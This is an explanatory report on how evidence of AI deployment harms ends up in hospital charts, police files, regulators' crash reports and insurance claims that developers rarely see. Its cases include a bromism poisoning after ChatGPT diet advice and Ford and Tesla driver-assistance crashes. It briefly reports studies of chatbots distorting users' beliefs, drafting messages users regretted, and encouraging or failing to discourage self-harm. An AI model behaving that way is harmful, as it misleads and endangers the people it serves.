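# Who holds the evidence of AI deployment harms that developers never observe

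## What developers can see and why harm shows up elsewhere

After a company releases an AI system, most of what it learns about the system comes from the product itself, through users' inputs, the system's outputs, error reports, ratings and usage counts. Injuries, wrongful arrests, lawsuits and deaths show up elsewhere, in records such as hospital charts, police files, insurance claims and court documents. The people who keep these records often don't know that an AI system was involved, and the company often doesn't know that anything happened.

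*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a medical case report, describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first mentioned no medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range, and his doctors diagnosed bromism, a form of bromide poisoning common in the early 20th century but now rare. He could explain what had happened only after treatment began to work. He had wanted to cut chloride out of his diet and, after consulting OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, had spent three months replacing table salt with sodium bromide he got online.

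The doctors never obtained the conversation. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, put a similar question to 3.5, and received an answer that included bromide and gave no specific health warning. Their test makes his account plausible, but they concede that they will never know for certain what he read. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that when a reporter asked OpenAI about the case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which say that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

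### Terms, and the three records that establish a harm

The *developer* is the organisation that builds an AI model or system, in this case OpenAI. The term in European Union law is "provider". A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a hospital, a police force or a law firm. The bromism case has no deployer, since the man used ChatGPT directly. *Telemetry* is data that a product automatically sends back to its developer, such as logs, crash signals and flagged conversations. *Ground truth* is a record of what happened to a person or to property that people can use to check an AI system's output. The blood test is ground truth about the poisoning, but not about its cause. *Exposure* is how much people used a system, measured in miles, patients, searches or conversations. Dividing a count of harms by exposure gives a rate.

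An *incident* is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, and a *near miss* is one that could have caused harm but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that institutions draw the line between them differently. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports, accepts alleged harms and near harms. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", a term that mostly covers harm that has already occurred. If someone read the same advice about bromide, checked it and ate none, the database could list the event, but the Act would not require anyone to report it.

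Whatever the definition, three records have to come together before anyone can say that an AI system harmed a person:

- a record that someone used the system, and what it produced;
- a record that a harm occurred;
- a record, or at least a reasoned finding, that the use contributed to the harm.

In the bromism case, OpenAI may have held the chat log, if the man had not deleted it, and the hospital held the diagnosis. Nobody had a record connecting the two, and the connection rested on the recovering patient's memory and the doctors' own experiment. Joining a record of use to a record of harm, called *linkage*, requires something that both records share. A chat log identifies an account and a time, while a hospital chart identifies a patient and a date of admission.

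Even with the chat log and the medical chart side by side, people could disagree about how much the chatbot contributed. The man had studied nutrition at college and had already decided to experiment on himself, and the doctors suspect that the answer he read concerned other uses of bromide, such as cleaning.

### Who holds which information

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, sort what anyone can know about a released system into three layers:

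- *Integration and usage*: which applications include a model, in which industries and countries, and how heavily they use it. The main holder is the host, the company whose servers run the model.
- *Application use*: what people do with a particular application, as its logs and user feedback show. The main holder is the company that offers the application.
- *Incidents and impacts*: adverse events, near misses and wider effects on society. Incident reports, surveys of affected people and economic statistics supply this layer, and no company in the supply chain collects it as a matter of course.

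One company can fill several roles. For ChatGPT, OpenAI is the developer, a host and the application provider, so it alone holds almost all of the first two layers. It still could not see what happened in the emergency department. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) lists affected people as a separate group in the chain, alongside hosts, application providers and users, because they may have no dealings with any of the companies.

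Stein and colleagues want governments to connect the layers, for example by matching incident data with usage data. They use precedents from medicines and transport to argue for what should be collected, but they did not test whether the connected data would prevent harm. Their argument shows why more data from one layer cannot replace data from another, since even a perfect count of conversations by industry would not record injuries.

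Outsiders cannot easily join up this information themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose. The average was about 41 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and usage after release and its impact were among the topics on which companies disclosed least. A low score can mean that a company is withholding information or that it doesn't have it, and the index does not show which. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a progress report by Pratt and Tanjaya from the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes both problems. Model developers may lack data from deployment, application companies may have data that privacy rules or competition stop them from sharing, and everyone has reason to worry about the scrutiny that disclosure brings.

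### Why telemetry misses harm

Sidhu and colleagues describe how developers usually monitor their systems. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless, screen inputs and outputs as they pass. Slower, more thorough programs re-examine whatever the classifiers flag, and periodic reviews of aggregated logs catch failures that real-time screening misses. These methods examine only what passes through the system, and they can miss harm in several ways.

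Developers most often miss harm because it happens later and somewhere else. Three months passed between the man's change of diet and his arrival at hospital, and nothing obliged him to go back and tell the chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, for signs that it was distorting users' beliefs, judgements or actions. The study mostly measured the *potential* for such harm, because the researchers often couldn't see what users went on to do. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Evidence of actual harm came from users who described it themselves, such as people who had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it ("it wasn't me"). If someone felt the same regret but never told Claude, the conversation would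 not show it. Makers of physical products can also learn of harm late, as Ford did with two fatal crashes involving its driver-assistance system.

A detector also finds only what it was built to find. A filter for threats or weapons instructions would be unlikely to stop a question about substitutes for chloride, which looks like chemistry homework. User ratings can also mislead a developer who treats approval as a sign of safety. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm drew more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

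A business customer often stands between the developer and the user. Duolingo Max, a language-learning application, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, but its learners deal with Duolingo. The company hosting the model also processes their data, but Stein and colleagues note that both users and application companies expect it not to intrude. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a literature review and three workshops held for the US standards agency NIST with developers, deployers and officials. Citing the 2024 edition of the transparency index, it reports that developers don't know how customers use a model unless a deployer monitors or hears about that use and tells them. The deployer may not know either. One concern raised at the workshops was that employees use AI services for work through personal accounts, which leaves the employer with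 no record of that use.

Developers cannot see how others use open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Many companies run these models on rented cloud servers, where a host still receives the data. But people can also run them on their own machines, and then the hosts are what Stein and colleagues call "diffuse, small actors", from whom nobody can collect much. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated the spread of deepfake software, which fabricates realistic images or video of real people. They had no usage data, so they counted the stars that programmers had given to eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and assumed that each star lost half its weight every two years. Stars reflect programmers' interest in the software and are weak evidence of how many fakes people made.

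Some victims never used the system. Stein and colleagues give the example of recruiters who screen applications with AI and may turn people down because of their names. The applicant has no account, chat log or feedback button, and may not know that software was involved. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection. Only someone who can compare hundreds of decisions can see the pattern, and that is more likely to be the employer or a regulator than an applicant. Sidhu and colleagues argue that detecting harms with diffuse effects relies entirely on reports from those affected, which seems too hopeful in this case.

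Finally, privacy limits what data developers keep and how closely they examine it. Privacy rules confined Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so a person whose beliefs grew stranger over forty conversations would have appeared in their data as forty separate cases. Rao and colleagues add that activity logs may contain personal data that companies cannot lawfully share without consent, and that promises to business customers can also block sharing. These limits protect people from real dangers, and Stein and Dunlop themselves warn that government scanning of private chats would restrict political freedom. Even if developers kept every conversation forever, they would still have no record of most harms.

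### What people catch and monitors do not

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in those services. Sidhu and colleagues cite this figure, one of the few available on how much automated monitoring misses. Its meaning depends on how the study obtained it.

The study used Microsoft's internal incident database, which records faults in the company's cloud services along with their causes and repairs. It compared hundreds of thousands of resolved incidents connected with generative AI, from June 2020 to February 2024, with incidents from other cloud services over the same period. People, meaning both Microsoft's engineers and its customers, reported only 13.7% of the incidents in the other services.

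Chen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to immaturity. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for older kinds of software. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 distinct ones for every 100 incidents they caught, compared with 74 in other services. More sensitive monitors would have raised more false alarms, which already made up 11% of the AI monitors' alerts. The data end in February 2024, so the 38.3% figure may well be out of date.

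The larger limitation is that these incidents are service failures. Among the severe cases that the researchers classified by hand, about half were slow or unavailable services, 36% were failed deployments and 14.5% were invalid outputs, such as poor answers or malfunctioning content filters. None of the categories covers injury, so the study cannot show that people discover 38% of the harms AI causes. It does show that people had to report more than a third of the known faults in a company's own systems, where monitors are most likely to catch them. The database omits faults that neither a person nor a monitor noticed. Automated detection is unlikely to do better with harm outside those systems, such as a poisoning in someone's kitchen.

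### From a harm to a record

If automated tools do not detect a harm, someone must notice it, suspect that AI contributed, identify the system involved, and then report the harm to somebody who keeps a record. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Step | Share that gets through | Left out of 1,000 harms |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | 0.6 | 600 |
| Someone attributes it to AI | 0.3 | 180 |
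| Someone identifies the system | 0.5 | 90 |
| Someone reports it | 0.2 | 18 |

Each share applies to the harms left after the previous step, so the overall share is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.018. In this example, 1.8% of harms reach a record, even though no single step loses more than 80% of the harms that reach it.

The bromism case passed all four steps. The man became ill enough to need a hospital, recovered enough to mention ChatGPT, and gave dates that let his doctors narrow down the version. His doctors then chose to write up the case. Many people who could report do not, some because they fear liability. But even if a rule made everyone who reached the last step file a report, the total in this example would rise only from 18 to 90. The other 910 harms drop out at earlier steps, before anyone knows there is anything to report.

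The share of harms that people notice also varies by type. Someone nearly always notices a death, but a job applicant may never learn that they were discriminated against. A database with a hundred deaths and ten cases of discrimination therefore cannot show which is more common.

### Why more reports need not mean more danger

The chain is only part of what produces a count of incidents. The whole of it is:

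*reports = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms that reach a record*

Suppose that people hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot and one in 10,000 does harm. That makes 1,000 harms and, if 1.8% of them are reported, 18 reports. The next year there are 36 reports. The chatbot could have become twice as dangerous, people could have used it twice as much, or press coverage could have made users and doctors twice as likely to suspect it. Only the first would mean that each conversation had become riskier, and we couldn't tell from the count alone which one happened.

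Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, try to separate these factors by estimating exposure, "the opportunity for harm to occur", apart from harm itself. In their worked case, exposure is the number of conversations in which Americans raised suicide or self-harm with a chatbot, and harm is the number of those in which the chatbot encouraged the idea or failed to discourage it. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise. But they estimate that harmful conversations rose by a factor of only 1.7, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while exposure tripled from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share of these conversations that were harmful fell by nearly half.

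The estimate is rough and is presented as such, because it applies OpenAI's published figures on its own users, and its grading of its own models' answers, to every other chatbot. The simulation gives a 59% probability that use grew while harm per conversation fell and a 10% probability that the risk was escalating, and leaves the rest undetermined. The estimate counts bad answers because no source reports how many of those conversations ended in injury. It also puts the number of harmful conversations 1.6 million higher in 2025 than in 2024, so a falling rate did not mean fewer people were at risk.

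Self-driving cars are a rare case in which somebody has measured exposure directly. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports from January 2019 to February 2025 with incidents that the AI Incident Database had gathered from the press. The monthly counts were barely correlated (0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement), and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not make them match. Incidents per million miles, which could be calculated only because state law requires companies to report mileage, drifted downwards between late 2020 and late 2024, while the monthly count of incidents stayed flat. The decline in the rate was too small and irregular to rule out chance.

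## Driver-assistance crashes in police and investigators' files

Many more people drive cars with *driver assistance* than ride in self-driving ones. With driver assistance, which engineers call Level 2 automation, software controls both steering and speed while a human supervises. Examples include Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot. The developer is usually the carmaker, and the car sends it telemetry (called "telematics" in the industry) over a mobile or Wi-Fi connection.

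When such a car crashes, the police usually write the first detailed record. In a few serious cases, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, also investigates. It establishes the causes of accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot impose them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, can impose changes and require companies to report crashes.

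### Two crashes that Ford heard about late

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph with BlueCruise in hands-free mode hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. Eight days later, in Philadelphia, another Mach-E in the same mode hit a stationary car at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The stationary car's driver had pulled up behind a broken-down car to help its driver, and both of them died. In both crashes, neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or swerved.

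*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (NTSB, 2026) reconstructs both crashes and traces how Ford found out about them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash on 8 March, nearly two weeks afterwards, because the driver had written about it on an online forum that Ford's staff monitor. Ford got the police report the next day and reported the crash to NHTSA. Ford took about a month to learn of the Philadelphia crash. On 2 April, a state police officer asked an NTSB investigator whether the board had any experience with BlueCruise. The NTSB then contacted Ford, which first heard of the crash on 4 April.

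Both cars had been sending Ford data. Three separate programmes were involved:

| Programme | What it collects | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telematic One | Speed, location and BlueCruise status, every second on approved motorways | Ends 5 min 30 s before the crash | Nothing from the trip |
| Telematic Two | Changes in the driver's gaze, alerts and driving mode, from a random sample of cars | Ends 6 s before the crash | Ends 23 s before the crash |
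| 911 Assist | Airbag deployment and basic motion, when the car calls the emergency services | No call | Call began 2 s after the crash and took about 7 min to complete |

Ford had not designed any of these to find crashes that involved BlueCruise. The first two did not send data on airbag deployments. 911 Assist, which is off until a driver enables it, did not send BlueCruise's status.

In Philadelphia, one programme recorded that the car was in hands-free mode 23 seconds before the impact, and another recorded that it had crashed and its airbags had fired. Ford removes identities from the data it uses for testing, but it can trace a dataset to a particular car when it investigates something. The NTSB does not say when each record reached Ford. If both had arrived by the next morning, Ford could have matched them and found the crash then, a month before a police officer's question led the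 NTSB to call.

### What the police had, and what they could not tell

Ford's own data would also have given a misleading picture of the drivers' attention. A camera on the steering column tracks where the driver is looking, and the system warns after five seconds of looking away, but a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarts the count. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked mostly at the navigation screen, with three brief glances at the road, and the system rated him attentive.

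In Philadelphia, the driver-monitoring system rated the driver attentive with high confidence and recorded her looking through the windscreen for the whole five seconds. A still image from the same camera showed a dark object in her hand near the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators had another driver in a similar Mach-E look at a phone in that position, and the system consistently classified his gaze as "Front Windshield".

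The police held evidence that no carmaker collects. In Philadelphia, officers smelled alcohol on the driver's breath and later got a warrant for a blood sample. A hospital test three and a half hours after the crash had found an alcohol level of 0.126 grams per decilitre, above the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. In San Antonio, the man killed in the Honda had been drinking heavily, which may be why he had stopped in the middle of a motorway.

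The NTSB named the Ford drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes, and linked it to distraction and overreliance on BlueCruise. It also found that the design of Ford's systems contributed. In San Antonio, the car could not detect and respond to the stationary Honda, and in Philadelphia, BlueCruise allowed the car to travel far too fast.

The police could not establish for themselves whether BlueCruise had been on. Both forces read the Fords' airbag control modules, which store five seconds of data on speed, braking and seat belts. Federal rules specify much of what these recorders must capture, but they do not require data on driver assistance. The police therefore had only the drivers' own accounts. The San Antonio driver told officers that BlueCruise was engaged. The Philadelphia driver said that her car was in "auto drive" and that she had been doing no more than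 64 mph, but the recorder showed 72.

To check whether BlueCruise was on, the NTSB had to remove other modules from the cars and have Ford decrypt them, and one type required a special tool from Ford's supplier. Even so, the BlueCruise module from San Antonio contained nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the car had lost power, but police video showed its hazard lights flashing afterwards. The NTSB concluded that without Ford's help, neither it nor the police could have determined whether the system was on. Most crashes never get an NTSB investigation, so if a driver dies or chooses not to mention the software, the police file may show an ordinary rear-end collision.

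Two of the board's six new recommendations deal with these records. The board asked NHTSA to require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify their makers automatically of reportable crashes, and to require the cars' crash recorders to log whether the system was available, what alerts it gave and what faults occurred. The board had asked for better recording in 2017. NHTSA planned a first step towards such a rule, then dropped it in 2025. Since July 2022, the European Union has required new car models to have recorders that log the state of safety systems.

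### Tesla's telemetry gap

Unlike Ford, Tesla uses telemetry to detect crashes. NHTSA examined this telemetry in EA22002, its investigation of whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla receives crash data only if the car has a mobile signal and the crash has not damaged the antenna. Even then, it largely receives data only for crashes with "pyrotechnic deployment", meaning the car fired a safety device such as an airbag. NHTSA says only 18% of the crashes reported to US police in 2021 involved an airbag deployment.

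The 18% covers all kinds of cars and driving, including low-speed bumps in town, so it does not show that Tesla misses 82% of Autopilot crashes. Autopilot crashes could easily be more violent on average, since people often use such systems at motorway speeds. Pyrotechnic devices also include seat-belt tensioners and a bonnet mechanism that protects pedestrians, and these can fire when the airbags do not.

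Suppose such a device fires in 60% of police-reported Autopilot crashes and 90% of those cars get a signal out. Telemetry would then catch 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the crashes and miss 46%. If the device fired in 18% of crashes instead, telemetry would miss 84%. These inputs are invented, and NHTSA does not give the real share for Autopilot. Tesla may still learn of crashes that telemetry misses through customers, claims and the press.

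NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla had not learned of through telemetry, and it warned that even severe crashes could go unnoticed. The missed crashes are unlikely to be a random sample of all crashes. For example, a car that hits a cyclist may barely slow down and set off no airbags or other safety devices, even if the cyclist is badly hurt.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes, reported up to August 2023, in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation, sets aside 489 of them for several reasons at once, including insufficient data. The more detailed breakdown gives a much smaller number for missing evidence:

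| Outcome of the review | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Kept: hit something in the car's path | 211 |
| Kept: lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| Kept: driver switched off automatic steering by accident | 111 |
| Set aside: indeterminate | 131 |
| Set aside: other vehicle at fault | 165 |
| Set aside: Autopilot not fully engaged, or crash unrelated | 81 |
| Set aside: crash involving FSD Beta, another Tesla driving system | 75 |
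| Set aside: other | 37 |

Investigators could not reach a finding in 131 crashes, or 14%, and four of those were fatal. Autopilot was not fully engaged or had no bearing in 81 crashes, which shows that an allegation in a police report or news story can be wrong.

NHTSA also had little data on some of the crashes it kept in its review. It studied 143 of the 211 frontal crashes in detail, and 109 of those had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. In 59 of the 109, the driver could have seen it for at least five seconds. For the 510 most recent crashes in the review, NHTSA relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

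The evidence was still good enough to act on. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, covering every model it had built with Autopilot. NHTSA had examined how the crashes happened and found that drivers repeatedly failed to react to visible hazards. That pattern pointed to a defect regardless of the total number of crashes. NHTSA had not tried to calculate a crash rate, which the gaps would have made unreliable.

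### The Standing General Order

Much of NHTSA's information on these crashes comes from a rule called the Standing General Order, in force since 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) is the current version. For a crash involving Level 2 driver assistance, it works like this:

1. The company must be on NHTSA's list. The list includes carmakers, suppliers of parts and software, and operators of self-driving vehicles.
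2. The crash must happen on a public road in the United States, with the system engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and its end. A failed attempt to switch the system on counts.
3. Someone must die or go to hospital for treatment, an airbag must fire in any vehicle involved, or a vehicle must hit a "vulnerable road user" such as a pedestrian or cyclist.
4. The company must receive notice of the crash.
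5. It then has five calendar days to report, and must send an update the following month if it learns something materially new.

Self-driving vehicles have stricter rules, including monthly reports of many minor collisions. Companies that report late or untruthfully risk penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The current version of the reporting rules took effect in June 2025 and loosened the requirements for Level 2 driver assistance. Companies previously had one day to report a death, a hospital trip or a collision with a vulnerable road user. They also had to report crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, a requirement that now applies only to self-driving vehicles. A fall in Level 2 reports after June 2025 could therefore result from the rule change.

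Step 4 is a *notice trigger*, which means the duty to report begins only when the company learns of the event. Notice triggers also appear in AI laws. NHTSA defines notice broadly, as information from any source and in any form, including press stories, customer complaints and lawsuits, even if the company has not verified it.

But the order does not require companies to look for crashes. Ford reported the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened and still met the deadline, because it had learned of the crash only the day before. A company therefore takes on more reporting duties if it builds a good crash detector. It is also unclear when information counts as received. The definition of notice includes electronic "vehicle reports", so someone could argue that Ford had notice of the Philadelphia crash when it received the 911 Assist data, even if nobody there had read it. The NTSB dated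 Ford's knowledge from its own call in April and did not accuse the company of reporting late.

Tesla's reports have raised the opposite problem, because the company may have had the information and delayed reporting it. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit, AQ25002, because Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. To decide whether the reports broke the rules, NHTSA has to establish when Tesla received notice of each crash, and the best evidence of that is in Tesla's own systems.

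The public sees less of each report than NHTSA does. Companies can ask to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. Tesla has done this for the narratives in many of its reports, so outsiders can count its crashes but often cannot read how they happened. In the *Washington Post*'s lawsuit against NHTSA over withheld crash data, Tesla argued in 2025 that competitors could use the information to judge how well each version of its system worked. That worry is plausible for software versions but harder to accept for whole narratives, since police reports describe the same collisions. NHTSA refuses confidentiality for the rest of the form largely because the police already make that kind of information available.

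### Why the best-informed company looks worst

By the end of 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 Level 2 reports, about 85% of the total. The NTSB found that the next two carmakers had filed 99 and 60, and that nine had filed fewer than ten each. Ford had filed 35. Yet in a study of nine large carmakers other than Tesla, more than half of the 2023 models had the technology that Level 2 driving requires.

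Telemetry was the source for 83% of Tesla's reports. Ford listed telemetry as the source for two of its 35 reports, though according to the description in one of them, the driver had reported the crash. Drivers or their representatives were the source for 16 of Ford's reports, and the source for another 11 is unknown. The NTSB concluded that Level 2 crashes are probably underreported and that the database does not show their full extent.

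Better detection does not explain the whole difference. Excluding every report that came from telemetry, Tesla still filed about 415, more than four times as many as the next company. Without telemetry, Tesla would have reported more than 415, because some of the excluded crashes would have come to light in other ways. NHTSA also concluded that telemetry did not fully account for the difference between Tesla and its competitors. Differences in how far people drove with the system on may explain some of the rest, but companies do not have to report that distance.

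### When the driver adds the software

The carmaker may know even less when the driver-assistance system is another company's product. Comma.ai sells a device that owners attach to their car's windscreen. The device runs openpilot, open-source software that steers and controls speed through the car's electronics. In September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation (PE26007) of openpilot over five crashes it had found through company reports, a consumer complaint and the police. One of the devices apparently ran third-party software.

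Evidence about a crash like this is scattered. The carmaker may receive a crash signal without knowing that an add-on was steering. A police officer will record the car's make and model, but may not recognise the device, or even see it if the owner has taken it down. The device's maker could learn a lot from its data, but only if the device was online and its software still sent data back, a function that people who modify open-source software can remove.

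NHTSA has listed comma.ai under its Standing General Order, which applies to any Level 2 car fitted with a listed company's hardware or software. On a plain reading, comma.ai would have to report a crash involving its device even if the owner had installed another group's software, provided it received notice of the crash. That software's developers would not have to report the crash unless NHTSA had listed them too.

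### Should companies have to look?

NHTSA's authority to collect these reports came up for renewal in 2026. Federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office for this kind of data collection, and NHTSA asked for another three years in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*. AAMVA, the association of state motor vehicle administrators, supported an extension in a draft comment. Consumer Reports also supported one in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, which called mandatory incident reporting "essential to the agency's safety mandate".

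Renewing the order would leave the notice trigger in place. The alternative is to require companies to make reasonable efforts to find crashes involving their systems. The argument for this duty is that a company decides what its cars transmit, and so largely decides which crashes it will have notice of. The NTSB's proposal for automatic crash notification is a duty of this kind. It would probably be fairly easy to implement, since many cars can already call the emergency services after a crash, but it would apply only to new cars and would still fail where a car had no signal or a damaged antenna.

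The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most large carmakers, asked NHTSA in its comments to stop collecting Level 2 reports altogether. According to the Alliance, NHTSA expects 3,704 driver-assistance reports a year. That is nearly six times the yearly average implied by the NTSB's counts up to 2025, although companies can file several reports about one crash. The Alliance thinks the estimate is too low and also the wrong measure of the work, because carmakers have to check every crash they hear about. It points out that they sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 injury, death and property-damage claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022 under a separate rule, though not all of those involved cars with driver assistance.

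Ford's experience supports the point about screening. At least 92% of the incidents it checks come from its insurance-service company, and only 8–14% of all the incidents it receives are even potentially reportable. But much of this work is finding out whether the system was on. If cars sent that information with their crash signals, Ford could avoid much of the search, so a duty to look could reduce the burden the Alliance describes.

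The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also argues that NHTSA would still have plenty of data without the order, from owners' complaints and the separate rule on claims, but the Autopilot investigation suggests otherwise. Of the 467 crashes that NHTSA kept, 12 were identified through owners' complaints and 10 through the separate rule. Reports under the order and press stories together accounted for 421, and Tesla's answers to the investigators for 259. Many crashes appeared in more than one group.

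If the order continues, the Alliance wants it to count only crashes in which the system was on during the last five seconds before impact, as international rules do, instead of the current 30. The two Ford crashes would still count because BlueCruise was on until impact, but some Tesla crashes might not. In its detailed review, NHTSA found 55 cases in which the driver had apparently switched off automatic steering by accident and the car then drifted out of its lane. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds later. The other 12 could drop out of the count, even though one of the dangers found in the investigation was that drivers wrongly believe the car is still steering.

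## Insurance claims as a record of AI harm

An insurance company may have a record of a crash that no federal agency investigates. Insurers also know how many cars they cover, including those that never crash, so they can calculate how often a given kind of car leads to a claim. NHTSA's crash reports alone do not allow that calculation.

### How a loss becomes a claim file

A *claim* is a request for payment under an insurance policy. In a first-party claim, policyholders ask their own insurer to pay for their own losses. In a liability claim, somebody else holds the policyholder responsible and seeks compensation from the policyholder's insurer. After a car crash, a liability claim usually goes through four steps:

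1. *Notice.* The policyholder or the injured person tells the insurer. Policies usually require prompt notice, and a policyholder who keeps quiet risks having to pay the whole loss.
2. *Investigation.* A claims adjuster collects photographs, statements, repair estimates, medical bills and any police report, and checks that the policy covers the loss.
3. *Fault.* The adjuster estimates each party's share of responsibility. If the policyholder was 70% responsible for a $20,000 loss, the insurer might offer $14,000. A court could later divide the blame differently.
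4. *Payment or refusal.* The insurer pays, negotiates or refuses, then records the amount and closes the file.

An insurance claim file can be better evidence than an incident report because the claimant has a financial reason to document every injury and the insurer has a financial reason to challenge anything doubtful. An incident database may include news stories that nobody checked to the same standard.

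An insurance adjuster needs to settle who pays, which may not require finding out why the software failed. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem for AI agents, systems that plan and take actions with little human oversight. Suppose a company's agent gives a customer false information. To tell whether the fault lay in the model or in the product built around it, an investigator may have to rerun the prompts on the bare model, check the data used to adapt it and review the documents it looked up. Without logs, the adjuster has "little more than the policyholder's own narrative". Even with logs, Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify the work. A typical claim file might therefore establish the loss and its cost but not the technical cause.

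### Losses that never become claims

Many losses never reach an insurer. A car owner whose policy has a $1,000 deductible, the amount policyholders must cover themselves, has no reason to claim for a $900 dent. Some drivers also don't report larger losses because they fear higher premiums. This is one reason why about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes in the United States go unreported to the police, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that motor insurers fund.

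People without insurance can claim only against somebody else, and they may get nothing if that person has no insurance either. Diffuse harms are also missing from claims records. For example, job applicants who never learn that software rejected them do not sue. Trout and colleagues note that insurers have no interest in harms that nobody can sue over.

Other losses reach an insurer but stay hidden from outsiders. Many lawsuits end in private settlements, often months or years after the event. Trout and colleagues also cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging findings, since a frank report on what went wrong could help the other side prove negligence. Even the insurer's own file may then omit the explanation of what went wrong.

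Cyber insurance gives some idea of how much harm a record of claims can miss. Trout and colleagues report that insurance covers only 28% of losses in the average breach at an insured business, and between 1% and 10% of cyber losses across the economy. These figures measure shares of money lost, so they do not show how many breaches insurers hear about, but they suggest that total payouts greatly understate the damage.

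### Waymo's claims compared with human drivers'

The best-known use of insurance claims to measure an AI system's safety involves Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, whose cars carry passengers without a human driver. Because Waymo also runs the fleet, claims against its cars reach the developer. But a claim over a privately owned car usually goes to the driver's insurer, which may have no reason to tell the carmaker.

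Waymo's first study with Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, covered 3.8 million driverless miles. The second, which Waymo (2024) announced that December, covered 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It counted liability claims for damage to other people's property and for injuries to other people. For the human baseline, Swiss Re used more than 500,000 claims from over 200 billion miles of driving. Multiplying the human claim rate by Waymo's mileage gives the number of claims human drivers would have produced over the same distance.

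| | Property damage | Bodily injury |
|---|---|---|
| Claims against Waymo | 9 | 2 |
| Claims expected from human drivers | 78 | 26 |
| Reduction compared with all human drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Reduction compared with drivers of the latest cars | 86% | 90% |

The average car on the road is several years old, so comparing Waymo only with the general population would credit its software with some of the benefits of a modern car, such as automatic braking. In the last row, the human drivers also had recent safety technology, and the result barely changed.

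Two injury claims are too few to give a precise estimate, however. If claims arrive at random, a fleet averaging anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 injury claims over this distance could plausibly have produced two. Against an expected 26, the reduction is therefore between about 72% and 99%. The same calculation for property damage gives about 78% to 95%. Both ranges treat the human baseline as exact, which it isn't. Both injury claims were still open, so the insurer had not yet settled what, if anything, it owed.

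The study treats liability claims as a proxy for crashes in which the insured driver was at fault. If a human runs a red light and hits a Waymo, the human's insurer normally pays. This is a sensible way to judge how well Waymo drives, but it leaves out some of the harm that occurs around its cars. If a Waymo brakes unnecessarily and the car behind hits it, adjusters often blame the driver behind, so the Waymo's part in the crash might never show up in a claim against the company. Liability claims also omit damage to Waymo's own cars.

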